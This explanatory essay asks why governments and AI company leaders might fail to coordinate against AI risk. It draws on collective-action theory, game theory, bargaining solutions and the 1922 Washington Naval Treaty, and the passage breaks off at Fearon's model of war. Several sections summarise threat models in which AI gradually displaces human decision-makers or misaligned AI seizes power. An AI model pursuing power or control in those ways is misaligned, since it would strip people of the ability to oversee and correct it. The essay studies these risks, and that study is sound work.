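# Why powerful actors may fail to coordinate against AI risk: dividing the gains from cooperation, and short-term against long-term power

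## Why it is puzzling that powerful actors might not stop AI from displacing them

Elite coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) is the question of whether the people and institutions that control how AI develops could agree to restrain it, and why they might not. They include governments, large companies, their leaders, and very wealthy people. Researchers who study the long-run effects of AI have described several ways it could lead to disempowerment, meaning a lasting loss of the ability to influence what happens. Ordinary citizens would presumably lose influence first, but on some accounts presidents, chief executives and billionaires would lose it too. They would keep their titles and perhaps their money, while machines made the important decisions.

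If that is right, the powerful have a selfish reason to slow AI down or to keep it under human control. They also have advantages that most groups with a common cause lack. There are few of them, they can pay experts to tell them what is coming, and they can talk to each other. Their failure to agree would therefore be puzzling.

Political scientists have studied this kind of puzzle in other settings. Powell (2004) treats civil wars, revolutions, strikes and litigation as instances of one "inefficiency puzzle", in which parties bargaining over how to divide a pie waste part of it, even though some division of the whole pie would have left all of them better off.

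### A handful of people who could telephone each other

Grace (2026) puts the puzzle about AI bluntly in *An easy coordination problem?*, a short post on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Grace questions the common view that competition between companies and countries makes restraint infeasible, and asks what the difficulty is in practice. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei run leading AI companies, and all four say that the technology poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. Grace asks whether a pause would really fail to happen if they talked it over and decided they all wanted one, and whether they would really be unable to win over the other people they needed or work out the verification and policing.

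One of those other people is the leader of China, and Grace considers the possible obstacles there too. Perhaps none of the company heads has his phone number, or he doesn't respond to reason or incentives, or he intends to build AI however dangerous it is to his own country, or they have nothing he wants. None of these obstacles sounds insurmountable. The four company heads are rich and clever, and one of them was on a world champion team at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. Grace suspects that they are not trying very hard.

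Her post consists of questions and does not show that a pause would hold, but it does rule out the vaguer answers. Calling the failure an "arms race" names it without explaining its cause. A real explanation has to show why a few people who know about the danger and can reach one another would still fail to coordinate.

Economics gives Grace some support. Economists long assumed that people with a common interest would act on it. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, a dictionary article on the theory he first published in 1965, explains what is wrong with that assumption. If a benefit reaches every member of a group whether or not they contributed, each member has a reason to let the others contribute. Even if all farmers would gain from a tariff, it can be irrational for any one of them to pay dues to the organisation that lobbies for it. Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities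 manage shared resources, recalls that this became known as the "zero contribution thesis". But the sentence she quotes from Olson begins with an exception for groups in which the number of individuals "is quite small".

Group size affects whether a member will act without an agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that a member who exercises restraint gives up 3 units and produces 10 for the group, shared equally. In a group of two, that member gets 5 back and will act even if the other doesn't, but in a group of ten it gets back only 1 and won't. If restraint instead means giving up 6, even a group of two needs an agreement, because neither member will give up 6 to get 5. If both act, each gets 5 from its own restraint and 5 from the other's, for a net gain of 4.

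Small numbers also make that bargain easier to strike. When two firms dominate an industry, each one's conduct has an obvious effect on the other's profits, so Olson expects them to keep negotiating until they reach the outcome that is best for the pair. Among a million people, one person's failure to contribute doesn't change anyone else's incentives, so there is no point in bargaining. David Hume noticed this in the eighteenth century, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* reproduces. He wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each can see that the whole project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but that a thousand neighbours cannot.

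Olson's optimism about small groups depends on conditions that matter for AI. He expects such groups to succeed if they have time to bargain, and bargaining is usually slow. His argument about collusion between a few firms also assumes that new firms cannot easily enter the industry, so four company heads who paused would need some assurance that a fifth would not undermine the pause. And the party that wants the common benefit most tends to carry more than its share of the burden, which Olson calls the "exploitation of the great by the small". Whoever feared AI most might therefore pause while the others carried on.

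### How owners and rulers could lose their influence

All of this assumes that powerful actors have something to lose, which is not obvious, since one would expect the people who own and command AI to benefit from it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the fullest argument that they could lose. It sets aside the familiar scenario in which an AI system seizes control by surprise, and considers what happens if AI gradually becomes a better substitute for people in nearly everything they do.

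Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But these systems also need people in order to run, and they think this dependence may matter more and is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a world without it. In the United States, about 60% of economic output pays for labour and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the total, so the economy is mostly people producing things for other people. States need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. Governments that depend less on their citizens, such as those that live off oil revenue instead of taxes, can be less responsive to them.

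That tie weakens once machines can do the work, and competition then pushes firms and states to rely on the machines. A firm whose managers insist on close oversight of every decision loses ground to a firm that lets AI systems choose its investments and suppliers. A state that relies on people for defence and administration risks falling behind one that does not. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the military case, in which commanders who compare human operators with faster and perhaps cheaper AI systems will conclude that the machines should take over, until operations become too complex for anyone to oversee. The paper adds the odd suggestion that the best arms control might be for each country to insist that its *adversaries* keep humans in charge.

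One part of society also cannot easily rescue another. If a government taxes AI firms and uses the revenue to support its citizens, household incomes recover, but citizens then depend on a state that no longer needs them. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend some of that profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

Formal position is weak protection against displacement by AI. A shareholder may own a company whose decisions nobody can follow. A politician may sign laws that AI systems drafted, recommended and will carry out. Kulveit and colleagues argue that those who resist handing decisions to AI eventually lose their places to those who do not. They distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay rich in absolute terms but control a shrinking share of what happens, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative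 disempowerment seems more likely for today's elites. It is also harder to notice, because growth could be fast and living standards high throughout.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the paper's co-author David Duvenaud gave an example from English history. Before the Industrial Revolution, the aristocracy owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs. When industry became an enormous new source of wealth, they mostly failed to share in it. As Duvenaud understands the history, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer. Kings who had once held absolute power became figureheads with little freedom to act.

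The aristocrats are a better comparison than the English kings, whose loss of power looks more like a forcible takeover followed by some prudent concessions than a gradual drift. Parliament had Charles I executed in 1649, and James II fled in 1688 after an invasion that leading politicians had invited. Duvenaud calls the economic part of the story one of the fuzzier ones. He says he has no decisive argument against people collecting some small rent from a machine economy forever, but claims they would be in a very vulnerable position.

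### Whether the powerful would lose together

Everyone could lose control at once. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that control is not always zero-sum, so one party's loss need not be another's gain. Three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, and a failure at one of them could affect many firms at the same time. In this example, the customers lose control together, but the three suppliers may not lose it.

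That gap is where the main objection comes in. Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to seize power, accepts much of the story as it applies to ordinary people in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Wages vanish, states lose their incentive to look after citizens, and influence flows to those who own capital and run governments and AI companies. He doubts the last step, in which these people lose out as well. If AI systems earn no wages, then all income is income from capital and goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, people can tax them. The leading states and companies answer to a few dozen individuals. Provided that engineers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their operators intend, each of those individuals could ask a truthful and extremely capable assistant whether the present course was leading to ruin. (Duvenaud agrees that such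 advice is the biggest reason for hope, but he thinks that people can all see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as they did before the First World War.)

Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. His guess comes from notes he calls very rough, written after a couple of days' reading. He also tried to build the best case against his own view, and found it more convincing than he had expected. That case requires many more parties than Grace's telephone call, with about twenty leading AI companies and several rival geopolitical blocs. All of them gain an edge by deploying AI that is not quite aligned, while people adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing.

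Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects ordinary selfishness to be enough to keep some humans in power, even without coordination. Shareholders, board members and officials want to keep their power, and they will favour arrangements that let them do so. If alignment is solved, an AI system that works for a human owner can pursue power about as well as one that works for nobody, though it must also keep the owner alive and defer to the owner's wishes about what the resources are eventually for. Rivals would still waste effort fighting one another, but some humans would end up in power, though perhaps not many. Greenblatt worries more about misaligned AI that seeks power for itself, or people who use AI to seize power.

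*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises the gradual accounts for assuming that technical progress would continue uninterrupted while people lost their influence. An interruption might give powerful actors the time that Olson's small groups need.

Who has a reason to cooperate depends on how these disagreements are resolved. If everyone gradually loses influence to AI, the powerful stand to lose together, and restraint is a common benefit in Olson's sense. They would also lose together if misaligned AI seized power, but an actor who trusts its own engineers may conclude that only its rivals' systems are dangerous and that the safest course is to build advanced AI first. If a few people end up with most of the power, those people gain, so the powerful no longer share an interest in restraint.

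Even in that case, most of today's elites lose. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that she expects extreme concentration of power to hurt almost everyone, including some current elites and people at AI companies that are not in the lead. She still thinks coordination against it could fail, and she does not count on powerful people suddenly becoming sensible, since there is a lot to gain. The likely winner has no reason to join an agreement, and before the contest is over, several actors may each believe they are the likely winner.

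Nobody can tell by observation which of these futures is coming. Whether powerful actors fully or only partly share an interest in stopping AI from displacing them depends on which future one expects, so an explanation of why they fail to cooperate should not assume that they all expect the same fate.

### Three simple games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a compact way to state these differences. In this example, two AI developers, A and B, can each restrain their work or race ahead. The first number in each cell is what A gets and the second is what B gets, and all the numbers are illustrative.

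Take the pair from Olson's kind of example, in which restraint costs 6 and brings 5 to each side. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | −1, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |

A does better by racing whether B restrains (5 against 4) or races (0 against −1). B reasons in the same way, so both race and get 0, although both could have had 4 by restraining. Mutual racing is an *equilibrium*, an outcome from which neither side gains by changing course alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the same structure with an ordinary sale, in which you have $5,000, I have a car, and each of us would most like to end up with both. People complete such sales every day, partly because keeping the other person's property is usually illegal, but rival governments have no comparable court to enforce a deal between them.

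Repeated interaction can enforce a deal without a court. Davidson thinks that the powerful would very probably face a prisoner's dilemma over and over, which allows stable cooperation. Whether cooperation is stable depends on the *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a party values a benefit one period from now relative to the same benefit today. Suppose that A and B restrain themselves for as long as both have always done so, and race forever after any breach. Keeping the deal is worth 4 + 4δ + 4δ² + …, which adds up to 4/(1 − δ). Breaking it brings 5 once and nothing afterwards. Keeping the deal is therefore worth at least as much as breaking it if δ is at least 0.2. Even fairly impatient parties could cooperate under these terms, but only if the cheated side is still around to retaliate.

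Kulveit and colleagues argue that winning is worth less if the winner later loses control. If that lowers the reward for racing alone from 5 to 3, the game becomes a *stag hunt*, named after hunters who can bring down a stag together or settle for a hare alone.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | −1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A no longer gains by racing when B restrains, since it would get 3 instead of 4. Its only reason to race is the fear that B will race. If A believes that B will restrain with probability *p*, A gets 4*p* − (1 − *p*) on average from restraint and 3*p* from racing, so it restrains when *p* is at least one half. Both parties like mutual restraint best, but they may still race if they doubt each other. Grace's challenge fits this game best, because talking and inspections can remove that doubt. In a single round of the prisoner's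 dilemma, A would race even if it were certain that B would restrain.

The *battle of the sexes* is named after a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. Here, A and B both prefer either of two treaties to none. A, which is ahead, wants the treaty that freezes everyone where they are, while B wants the one that lets it catch up first.

| | B backs a freeze | B backs catching up |
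|---|---|---|
| **A backs a freeze** | 6, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A backs catching up** | 0, 0 | 2, 6 |

Neither side gains by leaving a treaty once both have backed it, so trust is not an obstacle in this game. The difficulty is getting both to back the same treaty. If neither knows what the other will do, there is an equilibrium in which each holds out for its favourite three times out of four. They then agree only three times in eight, and each gets 1.5 on average, less than the 2 it would get from the other's favourite treaty.

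The *disagreement point* is what each party gets without an agreement, in this case 0 and 0. The *gains from cooperation*, or surplus, are how much more the parties would have in total with an agreement than without one. Either treaty produces a surplus of 8. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of outcomes in which no party can do better without another doing worse. If A and B can compensate each other in any amount, the frontier contains every way of splitting the 8, from all of it for A to all of it for B. Both want to reach the frontier, but each prefers the points on it that give it a larger share.

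### Shares and survival

That conflict over where to stop is one explanation for why powerful actors might fail to restrain AI. They all want a deal and would keep it, but each holds out for a larger share of the gains, and AI development continues while they argue.

The other explanation is that actors need power now. A company that pauses may lose its investors and best engineers to a competitor that did not, and a government that holds back may lose an election or a war. After that, it has little influence over the long-run future, however much it cares about it. In the repeated game, this corresponds to a player with a high discount factor being eliminated before the next round.

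The two explanations can operate together, but they call for different remedies. Leaders whose positions were perfectly secure could still deadlock over how to divide the gains from cooperation, so they would need a division rule that all could accept. Even after agreeing on every share, leaders could still race because none dared to fall behind. A division rule would then help only if it came with a guarantee that whoever paused would survive the pause.

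## Why there is no single correct way to divide the gains

Economists have devised many rules for dividing the gains from cooperation, and for several of these they have proved that no other rule has the same attractive properties. But the rules produce different divisions, so powerful actors who agreed to divide the gains by a rule could still disagree about which one to use.

This difficulty did not show in the choice between a freeze and catching up, because that choice was symmetric. If A and B toss a coin between the two treaties, each has an expected payoff of 4. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, point out that every impartial way of ranking outcomes recommends the coin toss in a game like this. They then look at a lopsided game in which one option pays 4 to the first party and 1 to the second, and the other pays 2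 to each. Adding up the payoffs favors the first option (5 against 4). Giving priority to the worse-off party favors the second (2 against 1). Multiplying the payoffs favors a coin toss, which gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5 and a product of 4.5, against 4 for either option alone.

Impartial principles rule out some options. If the options pay (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial principle favours the second, and a party that insisted on it would just be selfish. But in the lopsided game, each party can insist on its favourite option and cite an impartial principle that supports it. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that when parties can share a surplus in many ways, it is often unclear what counts as cooperating.

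### The bargaining problem

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) describes a negotiation in terms of a feasible set and a disagreement point. The *feasible set* S contains every pair of payoffs that A and B could reach by agreement. The disagreement point d, as before, is what they get without one. Nash measured payoffs in *utility*, a number that expresses how much a party wants an outcome. The utility of a gamble is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities, so an even chance of 4 or 0 has a utility of 2. Since the parties can agree to gamble, S contains every mixture of the outcomes in it, which makes it convex (its edge has no dents).

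A bargaining solution is a rule that takes S and d and returns one point in S. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains that such a rule can be read as a prediction of where rational bargainers will end up, which is how Nash meant it, or as the kind of advice an arbitrator gives.

If two negotiations have the same feasible payoffs (S) and the same disagreement payoffs (d), each rule gives them the same solution, whatever they are about. Kıbrıs notes that critics object to this. One party may have ten times the population of the other, or may have done most of the work that made the gains possible, but these facts affect the solution only if they change somebody's payoffs.

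Nash proposed four axioms, or properties that a reasonable solution should have:

- *Pareto optimality*: the deal is always on the Pareto frontier.
- *Symmetry*: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both get the same utility. Nash says this expresses "equality of bargaining skill".
- *Scale invariance*: changing the units in which we measure one party's utility does not change the actual deal.
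- *Contraction independence*: if some options disappear but the chosen deal is still available, the parties keep it. Economists often call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

He proved that only one rule satisfies all four. To see why, we take the feasible point where the product of the two gains over d is largest, and choose units so that d is (0, 0) and this point is (1, 1). No feasible pair can then add up to more than 2, because some mixture of that pair with (1, 1) would have a product above 1. Next, we draw a larger, symmetric set that contains S and whose upper edge is the line of pairs adding up to 2. By symmetry and Pareto optimality, the solution for the larger set must be (1, 1). That point is also in S, so by contraction independence it is the solution for S as well. By scale invariance, the result also holds in the original units.

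Critics of the Nash rule attack the axiom of contraction independence. Suppose that A and B can each get at most 1 from a deal, and that the best balanced deal gives each of them 0.75. The Nash rule selects that deal. A new inspection technique then makes possible a deal worth 1 to A and 0.7 to B, and all the earlier deals remain possible. The product of their gains rises from 0.5625 to 0.7, so the Nash rule switches to the new deal and B loses 0.05. B might reasonably object to losing when their joint prospects have improved, especially since the most either party could get is still 1.

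*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces contraction independence with *individual monotonicity*, which requires that a party never lose when more deals become possible and the other party's best prospect stays the same. The only rule that satisfies this axiom and Nash's other three gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for. In the inspection example, both parties would move up from 0.75 to about 0.77.

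The egalitarian solution, from Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977), gives both parties equal gains. Under this rule, neither party loses when more deals become possible, even if the best outcome available to either party changes. The utilitarian solution, an older idea, maximises total utility. It ignores the disagreement point, so it can leave a party worse off than it would be without a deal, unless we restrict the choice to deals that both parties prefer to no deal.

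In the table, u and v are the utilities of A and B, d₁ and d₂ are what they get without a deal, and m₁ and m₂ are the most each could get from a deal the other would still accept.

| Solution | What it selects | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | The largest product (u − d₁)(v − d₂) | Individual monotonicity |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | The best deal at which (u − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (v − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂) | Contraction independence |
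| Egalitarian | The best deal at which u − d₁ = v − d₂ | Scale invariance |
| Utilitarian | The largest sum u + v | Scale invariance and individual monotonicity |

### One unit and five answers

Suppose A and B have one unit of something to divide, such as revenue or permission to use computing power. If A gets x, its utility is x. B gets the remaining 1 − x, and its utility is √(1 − x). Both get 0 if they fail to agree. The square root means that each additional amount B gets adds less to its utility, which makes B risk-averse. Half the unit for certain is worth 0.707 to B, while an even chance of getting the whole unit or nothing is worth 0.5. Kıbrıs uses the same numbers in an example where the European Union and a country that wants to join it bargain over a tariff.

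The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of its best possible outcome. That outcome is worth 1 to each of them, so x = √(1 − x) and A gets 0.618. The egalitarian rule leads to the same equation here, because both parties start from 0 and could hope for 1. The Nash rule maximises x√(1 − x), which gives A 0.667. The utilitarian rule maximises x + √(1 − x) and gives A 0.75, because up to that point a little more is worth more to A than to B. Dividing the unit equally, without considering utility, gives A 0.5.

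B's share therefore ranges from a quarter to a half, depending on the rule. Each party would presumably favor the rule that gives it the larger share.

Under the Nash rule, B gets a third instead of a half because it is risk-averse. If its utility were simply its share, the problem would be symmetric and the two would split the gains equally. Kıbrıs reports that this holds generally for both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rules: a party does better when its opponent is more risk-averse. This seems plausible as a prediction, since the side that dreads a breakdown tends to give way, but it is odd as a principle of fairness. A government that was terrified of AI would get less from a treaty than one that could shrug off the treaty's collapse. The Nash rule also gives B a reason to misstate its preferences. If the rule divides the unit according to the preferences that A and B declare, B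 should claim to be indifferent to risk, and if both do so, each gets half.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also has awkward consequences. Suppose a regulator forbids A to hold more than 0.7 of the unit. The rule had given A only 0.618, but the ban lowers A's best prospect from 1 to 0.7, which cuts A's share to about 0.497. The Nash share stays at 0.667. A can complain that it has lost a fifth of its share because of deals that were never going to happen. B can answer that A's prospects really have shrunk, and that A's claim should shrink with them. I doubt any neutral calculation could show that either of them is mistaken.

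Each of these theorems shows that anyone who accepts its axioms must accept its rule. Someone who dislikes the rule can give up an axiom, and Kıbrıs stresses that an axiom need not be desirable in every application. Even symmetry can be dropped, and Nash's other axioms then allow a weight for each party's bargaining power. In this example, a weight of *p* for A and 1 − *p* for B gives A a share of 2*p*/(1 + *p*). Equal weights give A 0.667, as before, while a weight of one third gives A half the unit and a weight of 0.6 gives it three quarters. With the right weights, one can justify any division that leaves both parties with something.

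### Whether A's gain is larger than B's

If we now measure B's utility in units half as large, the number for every outcome doubles and B's utility becomes 2√(1 − x). B would still make all the same choices, including choices between gambles, but some of the recommended shares change.

| Solution | A's share | A's share when B's scale doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.750 | 0 |
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.667 |
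| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Egalitarian | 0.618 | 0.828 |
| Equal division | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Doubling B's utility does not change the Nash share, because every product doubles and the same division still gives the largest one. The Kalai-Smorodinsky share does not change either, because B's best prospect also doubles. Under the egalitarian rule, B now appears to gain a lot from each piece, so A needs far more to match B's gain. Solving x = 2√(1 − x) gives A a share of 0.828. The utilitarian rule gives B everything, because each piece now appears to do more good if it goes to B.

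The egalitarian and utilitarian rules make sense only if we can tell whether one party's gain is larger than another's, which people's choices don't reveal. In Nash's example, two boys, Bill and Jack, swap belongings. His solution raises Bill's utility by 12 and Jack's by 5, but this doesn't show that Bill gained more, because Nash treats the two utility functions as arbitrary. If the boys could also use money, and money measured utility well for both of them, each would make the same profit.

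Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes a split at the core of bargaining theory over whether utilities can be compared between parties. One view holds that they only encode each party's own preferences, and the other that they mean something concrete and comparable, such as willingness to pay. Ideas of fairness and efficiency usually need the second view. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, adds that bargainers may compare utilities either to make the total as large as possible or to share it equitably. Willingness to pay provides a common scale, but it gives a rich party's wishes more weight than a poor party's. It is also hard to see what scale would suit a government worried about invasion and a company worried about bankruptcy. Both would exaggerate how much they wanted each concession under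 a utilitarian rule, and understate how much it helped them under an egalitarian one.

Rachmilevitch tries to reconcile the rival rules by proposing that no party should get less than the lowest amount it would receive under the utilitarian, egalitarian and equal-loss rules (the last makes both parties fall equally far short of their best prospects). If a party complained, one could reply that at least one of these rules would have given it no more. For two parties, if we also require scale invariance and similar solutions to similar problems, the outcome must lie between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. In the example, A's share would have to be between 0.618 and 0.667. Adding one more axiom, about what happens when the disagreement point moves towards the deal, leaves only the Nash solution.

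The method fails with three or more parties because the equal-loss solution may not exist, and if we drop that solution from the list, no scale-invariant rule can satisfy the requirement. An agreement on AI would probably have to include more than two parties.

A more modest case for the Nash solution is that it could serve as a *Schelling point*, an outcome that people converge on because it stands out, as strangers who had to meet in a city might all go to the main station. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) concludes that it may be a good one. Parties could then adopt it without believing that it was uniquely fair. This seems to me the best argument for settling on a formula, but equal division also stands out, and far more people have heard of it. Stastny and colleagues worry that companies might build different ideas of fairness into the AI systems that negotiate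 for them, and that those systems would then fail to cooperate.

### Letting the parties haggle

The parties may not need a principle, because haggling would lead them to a particular division anyway. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that this can happen. In his model, A and B take turns proposing how to divide one unit until one accepts the other's proposal. Each round of delay reduces the value of a share, multiplying it by the discount factor δ₁ for A and δ₂ for B. For simplicity, each party's utility is now just its share.

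Let *a* be the share that A secures when it is A's turn to propose, and *b* the share that B secures when it is B's turn. A has to offer B only what B could get by refusing and waiting a round, so 1 − *a* = δ₂*b*. B reasons in the same way, so 1 − *b* = δ₁*a*. Solving the two equations gives A's share when it proposes first:

*a* = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂)

With δ₁ = 0.95 and δ₂ = 0.80, this is 0.20/0.24, or 0.833. B accepts the remaining 0.167 at once, because the 0.208 it could get in the next round by refusing is worth only 0.80 × 0.208, or 0.167, now. Every other division depends on a party making a threat it would not carry out.

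The answer is unique, but it depends entirely on how patient each party is and who makes the first offer. If B makes the first offer, A's share falls to 0.792. If A goes first but they exchange discount factors, A gets only 0.208. The order of offers matters less when the parties can reply quickly. As the time between offers approaches zero, with each side's impatience per year unchanged, A's share approaches 0.813 whoever starts, so patience is still an advantage. A company with a year's cash left is impatient in this sense, even if its founders are farsighted.

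If the parties are equally patient and lose almost nothing from delay, the outcome approaches the Nash solution, which gives risk-neutral parties like these half each. Nash thought that models of haggling and arguments from axioms could support each other. But the haggling model predicts what a party can extract, and the party that extracts less may still think the division unfair and try to reopen it later.

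Rubinstein's single equilibrium also depends on what the parties can do to each other between offers. In his model they only wait, whereas governments negotiating over AI would go on building it. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* lets the parties play a game with each other in every round that ends without agreement. If they are patient enough, there can be many equilibria, and in some of them they delay agreement even though they are fully rational and know everything about each other. Some versions still have a single equilibrium with immediate agreement.

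Adding a third party whose consent the others need causes a similar problem, because a straightforward extension of Rubinstein's model then has many equilibria. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, observes that Nash's axioms extend to any number of parties, but that no model of haggling among many has become standard. He offers a model in which each party chooses how tough to be and toughness risks a breakdown. It leads to equal shares, except that anyone who is more afraid of risk gets less, as in the Nash solution.

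### When two parties can leave out a third

So far every party has been able to block a deal. Suppose instead that three parties, A, B and C, are dividing one unit, and any two of them can decide the split. They might begin with a third each. A and B could then agree to take 0.5 each and leave C with nothing. C responds by offering A 0.6 and keeping 0.4, and A accepts because 0.6 is more than 0.5. B, left with nothing, offers C an even split, and C accepts because 0.5 is more than 0.4. *Split a dollar game*, a blog post, uses the same game to show how unstable an equal division is.

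A majority can overturn any other division too. In every division at least one party has something, and the other two can take it and share it, which makes both better off. Their new division can then be overturned in the same way.

The parties might stop somewhere out of caution, since a party that wins now could lose later, but theory offers little help in predicting where. Cho and Duggan (2003) cite a known result that in majority bargaining over money, any division can be an equilibrium if the parties are patient enough, though the original proof covers only groups of five or more. They also prove that if the parties are choosing a point on a single line, the outcome settles at the point the median party prefers. A vote on one number, such as the largest AI system that anyone may train, could therefore be stable even when a vote on who gets the computing power would not be.

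Governments do not submit to majority votes about their weapons or leading industries, but two of three powers could sign a pact without the third if together they controlled enough of the technology. The division changes if one party is indispensable. Suppose A makes chips that nobody else can make, and a pact works if either B or C joins it. B and C will then undercut each other until A gets almost all the gains. That division is stable because B and C can do nothing without A, but neither is likely to call it fair.

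### Principles that AI negotiators could invoke

Actual negotiators would probably argue more about population, past effort and sovereignty than about contraction independence. For example, three hypothetical parties might want to divide 100 units of permitted computing power. The leader has the best AI systems, the populous state has most of the people, and the supplier has provided much of the equipment and research.

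| Basis for the shares | Leader | Populous state | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present capability | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Population | 10 | 70 | 20 |
| Contribution | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Equal standing | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

Each party can cite a plausible principle under which it does best. The leader can argue that a treaty should start from how things stand now. The populous state can argue that AI will affect people and that people should count equally. The supplier can argue that the gains should go to those who made them possible.

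Equal standing is everyone's second choice in this example and would beat each of the other principles in a head-to-head vote, so it looks like a natural compromise if the parties consider only the four principles. If they don't, the leader and the populous state can still take 50 each. The parties also have to decide who counts as a party. If the leader is an alliance of three countries, equal shares per country give the alliance 60, which is what it originally wanted. "Contribution" is equally open to interpretation. It could mean money spent on research, chips delivered, or profits forgone by stopping, and a company about to overtake everyone could plausibly claim that it contributed the most by holding back.

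A principle can only produce an agreement if it gives each party more than it would have without one, which is called its disagreement point. Suppose that without an agreement the three would end up with the equivalent of 20, 10 and 5. The leader would then refuse a division by population, which gives it only 10, but the other three principles would still leave everyone better off. If utility is proportional to computing power, the Nash and egalitarian rules would both divide the remaining 65 equally, giving the parties about 41.7, 31.7 and 26.7. This differs from all the earlier divisions and favours whoever would do best without a deal, so each party has a reason to strengthen its position before negotiating.

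Stastny and colleagues mention climate policy as a case where disagreements about fairness have hindered cooperation between countries.

### Battleships in 1922

The great naval powers faced a similar choice after the First World War. They wanted to stop an expensive competition in battleships and had to decide how many each could keep. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, proposed limits that broadly followed existing strength. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the resulting Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922.

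According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the treaty limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of capital ships (chiefly battleships) each, Japan to 315,000 tons, and France and Italy to 175,000 tons each. The limits for the United States, Britain and Japan were in the ratio 5:5:3.

The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* recounts that Japanese naval planners had demanded at least 70% of American strength, while American planners insisted on no more than 60%. At the final American limit, the difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half ships of the largest size the treaty allowed. Both sides preferred either ratio to an open race, but they had no agreed principle for choosing one ratio over the other.

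The deadlock ended when Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, accepted 60% in return for a limit on fortifications. Under Article XIX, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to leave their fortifications and naval bases in specified Pacific territories as they were. A fleet that has to cross an ocean needs bases at the other end, so the clause made the larger American navy less dangerous to Japan. Some American naval officers disliked it for the same reason, and worried about the Philippines and Guam. The clause made the smaller ratio acceptable to Japan without settling what ratio Japan deserved.

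Katō had a further reason to accept because he saw that the Americans would have to reduce their fleet too, as The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, he suppressed vigorous protests from Japanese naval officers by appealing to good relations with the United States and the health of the national finances. So the bargain depended partly on Katō's authority over officers who thought Japan had received too little.

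Costlow, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, notes that the treaty also put no limit on the number of smaller warships, as long as they stayed within 10,000 tons and carried guns no larger than eight inches. The powers began to compete in cruisers instead, and had to meet again in 1927 and 1930.

By the mid-1930s, Japan's government no longer accepted a navy limited to a fraction of anyone else's and demanded parity with the United States and Britain. This amounted to basing the shares on equal standing instead of existing strength. Japan had other grievances too, since it had seized Manchuria in 1931 and was by then at odds with both countries over China. In December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty at the end of 1936. On 15 January 1936, as the U.S. Naval Institute recounts, its delegates walked out of a further naval conference in London.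 American and British leaders were not alarmed, because they were convinced they could win any arms race that followed.

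## How a dispute over shares can prevent any agreement

American and Japanese planners had no agreed principle for choosing between 60% and 70% in 1922, yet their governments still signed a treaty. Any acceptable split is better for both parties than no deal, so having many such splits does not by itself explain why parties fail to agree. Something else has to go wrong for a dispute over shares to prevent agreement. For example, the parties may disagree about what would happen without a deal, or each may be waiting for the other to give in.

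### Why some split is always better than a fight

Political scientists have studied this problem most carefully in the case of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when they could agree on a division beforehand and avoid the losses of war. His model applies to any contest where the parties can either share something or compete for all of it, so it can also describe a race to build advanced AI.

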